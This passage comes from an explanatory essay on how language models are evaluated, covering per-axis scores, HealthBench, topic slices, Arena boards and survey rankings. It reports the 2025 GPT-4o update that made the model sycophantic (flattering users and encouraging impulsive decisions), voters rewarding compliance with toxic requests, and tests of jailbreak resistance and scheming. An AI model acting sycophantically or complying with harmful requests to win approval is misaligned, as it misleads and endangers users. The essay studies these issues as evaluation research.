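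Another experiment gives better support for the claim about accuracy. Ye and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite its answers to the 89 hardest prompts in more words while keeping the content. A good judge should give both versions the same score on qualities that don't depend on length, so the researchers left out completeness and conciseness. GPT-4 gave both versions the same score more often when it rated separate skills than when it gave an overall rating, and more often still when it had a checklist of questions written for each prompt. The checklists took more work to prepare, and the researchers used them only for the hardest prompts.

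### How people and models rate separate qualities

FLASK and just-eval-instruct both rely mainly on GPT-4 for their ratings, while *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of rater. Four models answered up to 100 prompts from each of seven collections. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, using a multiple-choice question for each. The raters were GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and two groups of paid workers, one on Amazon Mechanical Turk and one hired through the company Scale.

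GPT-4 was the best model overall, with the top score in 10 of the 20 combinations of axis and rater. Claude v1.3 did better on understandability and harmlessness, though often by a narrow margin. Both models also rated answers, including their own, so the human ratings are safer to rely on.

On single responses, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.66 with the Mechanical Turk workers' ratings and at 0.56 with the Scale workers' ratings. Averaging the ratings over each collection of prompts raised the correlations to 0.85 and 0.90. A model's profile is therefore more trustworthy than the ratings of any one answer.

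However, the raters also had consistent biases that differed by axis. They agreed least about conciseness and understandability. Both language models scored conciseness lower than people did. On understandability, they gave most responses full marks, while people gave lower marks more often. This may partly explain the clarity scores in just-eval-instruct, where GPT-4 was also the judge. The answers may have differed in clarity, with GPT-4 scoring too leniently to separate them.

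### HealthBench

Since 2025, evaluators have increasingly replaced general definitions of quality with checklists for each prompt. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released that year. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and doctors wrote a list of criteria for each. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* puts the total at 48,000 criteria and reports that the judge model, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

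Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Every criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five axes:

- **Accuracy:** whether the response is correct and admits uncertainty where the evidence is unclear.
- **Completeness:** whether it includes everything important, such as risks and next steps.
- **Context awareness:** whether it suits the user's role and location, and asks for missing details.
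- **Communication quality:** whether the user can easily understand it.
- **Instruction following:** whether it does what the user asked, in the requested format.

The judge decides only whether the response meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. In one example, a user asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint won't stop bleeding and whose blood pressure is dropping. The response can earn 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the user to emergency help. A medical assistant built by the company Synduct mentioned fluids but gave no specific dose and never directed the user to emergency help, so it got 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, or −12%. Someone who saw only the −12% might think the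 medical advice was wrong, when the main failure was not telling the user to get help.

HealthBench also sorts conversations into seven themes, or slices. Depth is one of these themes, not an axis. Safety is neither a theme nor an axis, and dangerous mistakes lose points under whichever axis they fall. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the severe penalties, of 8 to 10 points, came under completeness, presumably because leaving out a warning can be as dangerous as giving bad advice. A reader who checks only accuracy would miss most of these penalties.

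OpenAI's own results for GPT-5 show why a separate count of errors is useful. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 scored 31.6%, while gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, scored 25.5%. But o3 made more than three times as many errors on the difficult conversations, with an error rate of 12.9% against 3.6% for gpt-5-main. In high-stakes situations, the rates were 3.4% and 1.8%. Many patients would rather have the model with fewer errors, but o3 can still get the higher score because a response can earn more points for what it includes than it loses for mistakes.

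Newer models also differ in their strengths and weaknesses. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan's health system and tested 18 models on them. The scores for four of those models follow, as percentages.

| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Completeness | Context awareness | Communication | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 62.7 | 69.4 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
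| Weblab-MedLLM | 51.0 | 53.5 | 62.6 | 38.0 | 47.2 | 71.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 49.8 | 57.7 | 43.0 | 51.9 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.6 | 50.6 | 36.6 | 33.9 | 71.0 | 81.9 |

Weblab-MedLLM and GPT-6-Luna have almost the same overall score, much as Vicuna and Llama did in 2023. Weblab-MedLLM, which had extra training on Japanese medical material, gives far more complete answers, while GPT-6-Luna gives far better explanations and takes more account of the user's situation. Gemma 4 31B ranked 13th overall but first on instruction following.

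Across all 18 models, the communication ranking put only about two thirds of model pairs in the same order as the overall ranking, and the instruction-following ranking agreed with the overall ranking little more often than chance. This is partly because these two axes hardly affect the overall score. Accuracy and completeness have 743 criteria, while communication has 75 and instruction following has 41. A model could get much worse at following instructions without its overall score changing much. However, a score based on 41 criteria is also less precise.

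Developers use these breakdowns to find faults in their models. *MedPsy* (2026), on small medical models designed to run on users' own devices, uses HealthBench's themes to find where its models fail and the axes to find how they fail. The models' weakest axes on the hard conversations were context awareness and instruction following. In the Japanese study, instruction following was the strongest axis on average, but context awareness was again the weakest, so it is probably a common weakness.

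Separate scores can also reveal damage from training. Hisada and colleagues compared Qwen3-Swallow-8B, a Japanese adaptation of a Chinese model, before and after reinforcement learning on conversations. The overall share of criteria met fell by 0.7 percentage points, which is well within the noise, but the share of communication criteria met fell by 11.3 points, which is outside it. A developer who saw only the total would have concluded that the extra training made no difference.

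*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) describes a similar case with an AI agent for industrial maintenance. Turning on extended reasoning raised the agent's clarity score from 61% to 92% and lowered its hallucination rate from 12% to 5%, but didn't help it retrieve data or carry out steps in the right order. It also made the agent 21.5% slower. The overall scores were similar with and without reasoning, so they were little help to an operator deciding whether the delay was worth it.

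Detailed criteria are useful only if they are right, and some of HealthBench's are wrong. Hisada and colleagues found a criterion that took 8 points off for desirable first-aid instructions, and a case where stopping a medication both earned 7 points and lost 10. Over a third of the problems they corrected were in the original test, and translation caused others. When Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told a user in Japan with chest pain to call 119, it scored 51% under the translated criteria, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 84% under the adapted criteria. Such errors hardly affected the ranking of models, because every model lost points for the same correct advice, but they matter much more to someone using the scores to decide what to fix.

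OpenAI still tends to lead with an overall score. In April 2026, it released HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinical work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 48.1 outside it, while responses written by doctors scored 43.7. The article raises the question of how much of the 11-point difference comes from the workspace and how much from the way the benchmark works, and the overall scores can't separate the two.

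Separate scores don't always change the conclusion, though. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 3,500 responses for accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and usefulness for health decisions. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses above those of older models and of other doctors, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The new model scored higher across the criteria, so it would also have had the highest overall score.

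### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

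A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review. OpenAI had tested it on maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that people liked the update. Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

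The users' approval was probably part of the problem. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the A/B test may have rewarded the same flattery that the training had encouraged. This is a serious problem for the argument that users' overall preferences give each quality its proper weight, because people may enjoy a flattering answer and still be worse off for taking its advice.

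But the rollback also shows a weakness of separate scores, which can only cover qualities that somebody has thought to measure. OpenAI already had a range of them, and none measured the quality that went wrong. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, whereas the people at risk were ordinary users asking for advice. The one warning came from testers who had a general feeling that something was wrong.

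OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. An average score can't enforce that rule, because a high enough helpfulness score would offset any amount of flattery.

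## The case for breaking results down by task type and topic

An overall score measures how well a model does on one mix of prompts, and few users send that mix. A software company may ask almost entirely about code, while a counselling charity may never ask about it. Separate scores for each axis of quality don't solve this, because each one averages over the same mix. Breaking results down by task type and topic lets readers see how the model does on the prompts most like their own.

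### How the mix of prompts can reverse a ranking

Suppose Model A answers 80% of coding prompts and 60% of requests for advice well, while Model B answers 70% of coding prompts and 66% of requests for advice well. In the table below, only the share of coding prompts in the test changes.

| Coding prompts | Advice prompts | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 65.0 | 67.0 | B |
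| 37.5% | 62.5% | 67.5 | 67.5 | Tie |
| 50% | 50% | 70.0 | 68.0 | A |

Model A is 10 points ahead on coding and 6 behind on advice, so it leads overall whenever coding prompts make up more than 6/(10 + 6), or 37.5%, of the test. Model A's score also rises from 65 to 70, which someone comparing an old test with a new one might mistake for an improvement in the model.

Real tests differ at least this much in what they contain. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, which gathers 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks and labels each one by subject and skill. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test of knowledge, but 25.5% of the prompts from Arena. The Korean counterpart of MMLU consists mostly of science and technology questions (76.1%), so a model that does worse on it than on MMLU may be weaker at science, not at Korean.

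The paper also measured how much the mix of questions matters. It built test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, stratified by subject, and using either MixEval or Arena as a template. It repeated this 100 times with 15 open-weight models. On average, a model's accuracy varied by 3.4 percentage points between the four methods in English and by 5.0 in Korean. The broad ranking stayed the same, but models of similar quality often changed places. For an imagined legal chatbot in English, the best choice changed from Qwen3-Next-80B to the smaller Qwen3-30B. For an imagined guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two models stayed the same and the ranking changed only lower down.

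The mix of prompts can also change within a single leaderboard. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles inside ordinary chats, and it said the new prompts tended to be longer and harder and more often involved coding. A model that is good at coding could gain a few points from this change without improving.

### How slices are made

The simplest method is to choose the categories first and write questions for each, as in MT-Bench. The labels are then usually right, but they cover only what the designers thought of. They may also leave out much of a question's other content. BenchHub's labels place 65.1% of the English questions outside the advertised subjects of their benchmarks. ToolBench, a test of whether models can use software tools, includes questions that require knowledge of old basketball rosters.

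Some labels describe the user instead of the prompt. Scale Labs took the latest job title from each user's CV and had a language model assign it to one of 12 professions. This can show which models engineers prefer, but an engineer's request for a recipe is grouped with questions about bridges.

When members of the public write the prompts, a language model now usually has to label them afterwards. BenchHub uses a small model trained for the purpose, with six broad subjects and 64 narrower ones. In checks against reference labels, it got the subject right 87.1% of the time, the skill 96.7% and whether a question was specific to a culture 98.6%. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that its results hold with labelling errors of up to 1.5%, far below BenchHub's 12.9% error rate for subjects.

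Labelling errors usually make models look more alike. If 13% of the "coding" prompts in the invented example were really requests for advice, Model A's 10-point lead on coding would shrink to about 8. The problem is much worse for rare topics. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that 0.6% of Arena prompts are about SQL, a language for querying databases. Suppose a labeller catches every SQL prompt but also applies the label to 1% of all other prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, the SQL slice would contain 600 real SQL prompts and 994 unrelated ones.

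The remaining option is to let the data suggest the slices. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, do this by building a tree of skills:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question tests, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups, then divides each group again, until every branch ends in a single question. At each step it tries several numbers of groups and keeps the division with the clearest separation.
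4. A language model names each group by summarising the skills inside it, working from the bottom of the tree to the top.

To find a model's weaknesses, the program starts at the top of the tree and tests whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if its larger subgroups are also below the threshold. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, for example, the program should move down the tree and report "abstract algebra" rather than "algebra." A flat list of categories can't adjust its level of detail like this. However, the tree still depends on the language model's descriptions, so its groups will be vague or wrong if those descriptions are.

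A tree also makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. If an evaluator compares two equally good models on 20 independent groups of questions, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An evaluator who searches hundreds of groups and publishes the worst result will almost certainly exaggerate how bad it is. A company can exploit this by choosing a group on which its model happens to lead. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct their tests for the number of groups, and suggest allowing for it when choosing the threshold.

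Checking suspected weaknesses on new questions is a better safeguard. Zeng and colleagues kept some questions out of the tree, sorted them into its groups afterwards, and found that models generally scored below the threshold in the groups the program had picked out. The individual figures may still be exaggerated, but most of the weaknesses seem real.

### What slices have revealed

Overall scores were especially misleading about open models in 2023, when several seemed to be catching up with OpenAI's. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 tag the prompts in just-eval-instruct by task and topic. The open models matched the GPT models in most categories but were clearly weaker on coding and maths tasks and on STEM topics (science, technology, engineering and maths), while the GPT models performed much more evenly. A free model would therefore have served someone who wanted help with everyday writing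 almost as well, but a programmer would soon have noticed the difference. GPT-4 could give a prompt several tags, however, so a coding question could count under both coding and STEM, and the gaps in these categories partly reflect the same weakness.

BenchHub shows how often models with similar overall scores have different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* defines the profile gap between two models as the average absolute difference between their accuracies in each category. In the invented example, the models differ by 10 points on coding and 6 on advice, so their profile gap is 8 points, even when their overall scores are equal.

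The paper calculated this for all pairs of models whose overall accuracy in English differed by no more than 5 points. The median overall difference was 1.24 points, but the median profile gap was 4.70 points across subjects and 5.02 across skills. The largest gap across subjects was 8.46 points. Some of the profile gap is noise, because chance differences cancel out in an overall score but add up in a measure that ignores their direction. Noise is less likely to explain why 29.5% of all model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports.

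Narrower categories can reveal larger differences. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those about geometric relationships that needed trigonometry. A single maths score would average the two results together.

Developers can use such results to choose training data. Zeng and colleagues generated one set of new maths problems for Llama 3.1 8B from the weaknesses EvalTree had found, and another from a general description of mathematical reasoning. With the same amount of data, the targeted problems improved accuracy 2.5 times as much. This is stronger evidence for breaking results down than a list of plausible weaknesses would be, because problems written for weaknesses the model didn't have should have helped no more than general ones.

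A low score on a slice doesn't always mean the model is bad at the task, though. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Arena's votes, they found a group of prompts about inclusive and ethical communication on which two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked far above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the prompts were toxic requests, and voters had preferred the models that complied over the ones that refused. The low scores reflected a disagreement about safety rather than poor communication. Someone still has to read the prompts to learn this, because the slice's name and ranking don't show it.

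### Measuring how even a model's performance is

A reader with only an overall score might want to know how much the model's performance varies across the benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes measuring this with HARMONY, a number from 0 to 1 that is highest when a model does equally well on all parts of a benchmark.

They first divide the benchmark's questions into subdomains. Two questions go together if the model assigns similar probabilities to possible words when working through the answers, so each model gets its own subdomains. Each subdomain i then has an accuracy aᵢ and a share of the questions wᵢ. If μ is the overall accuracy, the calculation is:

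Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

HARMONY = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

K is 1 for a subdomain with exactly average accuracy and falls towards 0 as the accuracy moves away from the average in either direction. Multiplying K by the subdomain's size and dividing by the total gives its weight, p. The last line is the entropy of these weights divided by its maximum. Entropy is a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. b determines how quickly K falls. It is proportional to the typical spread of the model's subdomain accuracies, with a minimum of 2 percentage points.

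The formula gives the following results for four invented models, each with four subdomains and an overall accuracy of 70%.

| Accuracy in each subdomain | Share of questions | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 25% each | 1.00 |
| 80%, 75%, 70%, 55% | 25% each | 0.69 |
| 90%, 80%, 70%, 40% | 25% each | 0.69 |
| 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.68 |

The third model's gaps are twice as large as the second's, but b also doubles, so the two models get the same value. HARMONY therefore depends more on the pattern of the differences than on their size. The last model is perfectly consistent and gets a low value only because most of the questions come from one subdomain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend the measure to reflect both kinds of imbalance, but a reader can't tell from a low value alone which kind is present.

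They calculated HARMONY for 36 open models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, and it differed widely between benchmarks. Where average HARMONY was low, it also tended to vary more between models (a correlation of −0.785), so an average that represents one model well may misrepresent another. Size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen and Llama models were less even than smaller ones, while larger Gemma and OLMo models were more even. In two OLMo models, HARMONY dipped early in training and then rose steadily. Overall accuracy changed only slightly, so it would not have shown most of that change.

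The researchers then removed questions that were too similar to others, which usually raised HARMONY. Accuracy stayed about the same on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. They conclude that averages are less trustworthy on uneven benchmarks. That is probably right, but their method removed as little as 5% of the questions from even benchmarks and up to 50% from uneven ones, so we would expect scores on the uneven ones to change more anyway.

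They recommend publishing HARMONY alongside accuracy to supplement slice scores, not replace them. A hospital could use it to learn that a model's biomedical score averages over uneven results, but would still need the slice scores to see where the model is weak.

### Arena's category boards

Arena publishes rankings for many subsets of its votes. Visitors see the overall ranking by default and can choose a category, such as coding, from a menu. Arena added a "hard prompts" category in 2024. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that each prompt got a point for every criterion it met, such as being specific, requiring expert knowledge or involving a real-world problem. Prompts with at least six points, about 20% of the total, went into the category. A different cutoff would give a different set of prompts and perhaps a different ranking.

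According to Arena's help page, the newer expert board uses prompts from expert contributors, and the newer occupational boards use prompts associated with particular fields. On 22 November 2026, the software and IT board had 3.1 million votes, about a third as many as the overall board. The ranks below are from those two boards on that date.

| Model | Overall rank | Software and IT rank |
|---|---|---|
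| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | Below 15 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | Below 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 132 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Instant) | 121 | 82 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks 26 places ahead of Kimi K2.5 overall, but 50 places behind it on software prompts. A programmer who chose between them by overall rank would pick the model that people with software questions like less.

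Ranks exaggerate the differences between models at the top. On Arena's overall board, Claude Opus 4.7 is 26 points behind the leader, so the leader should win 54% of their decided comparisons. On the software board it is 9 points behind, so the leader should win 51%. Its five-place rise therefore reflects a change of about three votes in a hundred. Claude Fable 5.2 drops out of the top 15 on the software board, but it isn't necessarily worse at software. It is 25 points behind the leader overall, and the same gap would put it outside the top 15 on the software board, where the fifteenth model is 22 points behind.

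The ratings themselves can't be compared between boards, because Bradley-Terry scores are only relative. Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher rating on the software board than on the overall board, but this doesn't mean its answers to software questions are better than its other answers.

### A ranking for each prompt

Narrow topics get few votes, which limits how finely results can be broken down. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts. Since few prompts are about SQL, Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total, which takes months. A ranking for a single SQL operation would take far longer.

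The Prompt-to-Leaderboard method predicts a ranking for any single prompt, so it doesn't need slices. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but gives each chat model a separate score for each prompt instead of one fixed score.

Frick and colleagues took small language models, with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score for each chat model. They trained these on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 chat models, to make the recorded votes as likely as possible. The trained model takes only the prompt as input, so it can rank the chat models before any of them has answered. It can rank them even on a rare topic because it learns from votes on related prompts, much as a person might guess that a model that is good at Python will also be good at SQL.

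The method ranks chat models for a company by predicting the votes for each of the company's past prompts and fitting one ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking to all the predictions. In tests on Chinese and maths prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the ranking from thousands of real votes. Both categories are common on Arena, however, so these tests don't show that the method would work as well for a topic with few votes there.

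The method predicted the winners in 41,507 votes kept out of training much better than Arena's overall ranking did. Its improvement over that ranking was several times as large as the ranking's improvement over assuming that every outcome is equally likely. Knowing the type of prompt therefore helps a lot in predicting which model people will prefer. For instance, the method predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would beat an early version of GPT-4o on arithmetic but lose to it when asked for a suspenseful horror story.

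Frick and colleagues also used these predictions to build a router, a system that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 they entered four versions on Arena as if they were ordinary chat models. The best reached first place with 1,389 points, while the strongest single model available to it, Gemini-exp-1206, had 1,364. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this 25-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. When the researchers compared each system's score in its weakest category, the lead was 51 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 57%. The router often sent maths prompts to o1 and creative ones to Gemini-exp-1206.

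The 25-point lead is probably a little too high because it comes from the highest-scoring of four versions. That version, based on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, beat two larger ones, which the researchers attribute to chance. But all four versions scored higher than Gemini-exp-1206, so choosing a model for each prompt does seem to help.

A router trained on votes might have learned only which model's style people like. To check this, Frick and colleagues tested it on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with answers that a program can mark. The largest version scored 59.3, higher than any single model it could choose from. Arena has since applied the same idea in a system called Max, which sends each prompt to the model it rates most capable of answering it.

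Prompt-to-Leaderboard still depends on Arena's voters. On a toxic request, it would presumably rank a model that complies higher than one that refuses, because voters have tended to prefer compliance. It also has scores only for the chat models in its training data, so a new model can't appear in any of the rankings until it has collected votes and the system has been retrained.

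## Do the separate axes rank models differently?

A profile helps someone choose a model only if the axes sometimes rank models differently. Otherwise, the total already gives the right order for every axis. Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-7b-chat had almost the same total but different strengths, as did Weblab-MedLLM and GPT-6-Luna. But a few such pairs are easy to find in a long list, and defenders of a single score can reply that most differences between models come from general ability and that much of the rest is noise.

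### The evidence for a general factor

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests more than a century ago, and they call whatever the tests have in common the general factor.

Researchers usually look for such a factor in language models with principal component analysis. They start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. With eight benchmarks, the first component would explain 100% of the variation between models if the benchmarks all gave the same results, and 12.5% if they were equally variable and uncorrelated.

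In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied this method to dozens of open models and a set of standard benchmarks. The first component explained about 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpreted the first as general ability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming. This is strong evidence for a general factor, but it may not extend to tone or safety because all the benchmarks had answer keys. The models also ranged from very small to very large, which makes a general factor easier to find.

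Epoch AI returned to the question with newer models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). General capability was again the first component. The second component separated two groups of models. One group was good at agentic tasks, where a model acts through software tools, but relatively weak at vision and maths. The other group had the opposite pattern. Anthropic's Claude models were typical of the first group, which explains the title.

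Even a first component of 80% leaves a lot of room for different rankings. Suppose that any two of eight benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8. The first component then explains (1 + 7 × 0.8)/8 of the variation, or 82.5%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two benchmarks with correlation r put a random pair of models in opposite orders is:

arccos(r)/π

With r at 0.8, this is 20%, or one pair in five.

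Two benchmarks disagree more often about the order of models of similar quality. Suppose general ability accounts for 0.8 of the variance on each benchmark and factors specific to that benchmark account for 0.2. Among good models whose general ability is only half as spread out, the general part falls from 0.8 to 0.2, because variance depends on the square of the spread. It is then no larger than the specific part, so the correlation between two benchmarks drops to 0.5 and they put a third of the pairs in opposite orders. Even a large general factor can therefore be of limited help to a buyer who has already ruled out the weak models.

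### Which safety tests follow capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety is part of the general factor. The title is their term for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They used the first principal component of common benchmarks as each model's capability score, then correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks.

Many of the safety scores rose with capability. These included ETHICS, which tests moral judgements about short descriptions of situations, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. A model needs knowledge and careful reading to do well on either. Scores for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and for avoiding social bias and sycophancy did not reliably rise. On WMDP, which tests for knowledge that would help someone build weapons, more capable models were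 more dangerous.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of quality. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure, the Brier score, followed capability closely, while another, calibration error, did not. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Take two invented models that always state the correct confidence:

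| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Weak model | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |

Both models are equally well calibrated, but the strong model gets a much better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. A profile that used the Brier score to measure "honesty" would largely repeat the overall score, while one that used calibration error would add information.

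The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose researchers led the *Safetywashing* study, later found that frontier models ranked differently on capability and safety. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led nearly all general benchmarks but trailed other frontier models on safety. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind on capability and came first on safety.

Results for AI agents also depend on the test. Princeton's *Safety on GAIA* measures how often agents break safety rules while answering questions that require tools and web searches. Nine agents got the maximum safety score of 1.00, although their accuracy ranged from 20% to 75%. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* applies the same measure to simulated airline customer service. Among the eleven safest agents on that test, the three most accurate were also the three safest, and the three least accurate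 had the three lowest safety scores. One likely reason is that following the airline's policy is part of the job, so an agent that grants a forbidden refund fails on both accuracy and safety. GAIA probably gives agents few reasons to break a rule, in which case its safety scores can't separate careful agents from careless ones.

### HUMAINE

Most of this evidence comes from automatic tests. HUMAINE, the Prolific survey, is the best evidence on whether ordinary users rank models differently on different axes, because each participant judged the same pair of conversations on all four axes and overall.

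Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. They sampled from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match the census. Participants chose their own topics, and each message went to two models at once. The median conversation had six turns. An algorithm chose the pairings, favouring those whose outcome was hardest to predict. The study collected 119,890 judgements, five for each of about 24,000 comparisons.

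Their version of the Bradley-Terry formula, with its extra term for ties, is:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here η is model A's advantage over model B. It combines the gap between their scores with any extra liking for either model among people of the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The parameter ν measures how readily people call a tie on a given axis. When two models are equally good, η is 0 and the chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν).

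Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing the overall winner. For equally good models, these rates correspond to ν values of about 3.7 and 0.22. This difference has a large effect on the scores, as the table below shows for the case where model A has an advantage of 0.5. A win counts as one point and a tie as half a point.

| Question | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's average points |
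|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall winner | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 28% | 62% | 10% | 0.59 |

The same advantage raises a model's score far less on trust, so the models' trust scores are close together and small errors can move a model several places. Each model took part in about 1,700 comparisons on average, of which about 1,500 produced a clear overall winner but only about 600 produced a clear winner on trust.

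Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 was second. Behind them, Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3 were too close to separate with confidence. In their results, Petrova and colleagues put Gemini first on every axis, which supports using one score, because a buyer who wanted the best model and could afford it would have needed only the overall ranking. However, they contradict this in their discussion, where they put DeepSeek V3 first on communication style.

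The rankings differ more below first place. Grok 3 ranked 2nd on task performance but 8th on both communication style and fluidity. Magistral Medium ranked 2nd on fluidity, 7th on task performance and 12th on trust. DeepSeek V3, which did well on style, ranked 5th on task performance. Someone who wanted a model for analysis and couldn't use Gemini would have had a reason to try Grok 3 from its task performance rank, but not from its overall rank. Magistral's 12th place on trust is weaker evidence because many of the trust comparisons were ties.

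### What the ties on trust mean

Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the 65% tie rate. The models may have become too similar on safety for people to prefer one, or the conversations may not have given people enough to judge by. The first explanation would make a separate trust score redundant, while the second would mean the score is still needed but has to come from another kind of test.

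The formula can't distinguish between the two explanations, because ν rises under both. The content of the conversations favours the second. A language model later classified 71.5% of them as information seeking, and cooking and sports were among the most common subjects. A participant who asks both models for a soup recipe learns almost nothing about how they would treat a dangerous request. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, but few people can tell which of two plausible medical answers is wrong. Petrova and colleagues conclude that measuring perceived safety requires specialised scenarios.

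Participants nearly always picked an overall winner, even though they usually saw no difference in trust. So something other than trust must have decided most comparisons. Communication style is a plausible candidate, since people called ties on it only 17% to 20% of the time. If two models differ in safety but users can't see the difference, it can't affect their overall choice, and collecting more votes won't make the overall score reflect it.

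*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) describes the kind of test the survey called for. Its 904 scenarios cover honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction and oversight) and scheming. The model may face conflicting instructions, have access to simulated tools or deal with a user who becomes more insistent over several turns. Human raters checked that the scenarios were realistic. The scenarios bring out behaviour that a chat about recipes wouldn't, but they come from researchers rather than users.

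### How the survey got its four axes

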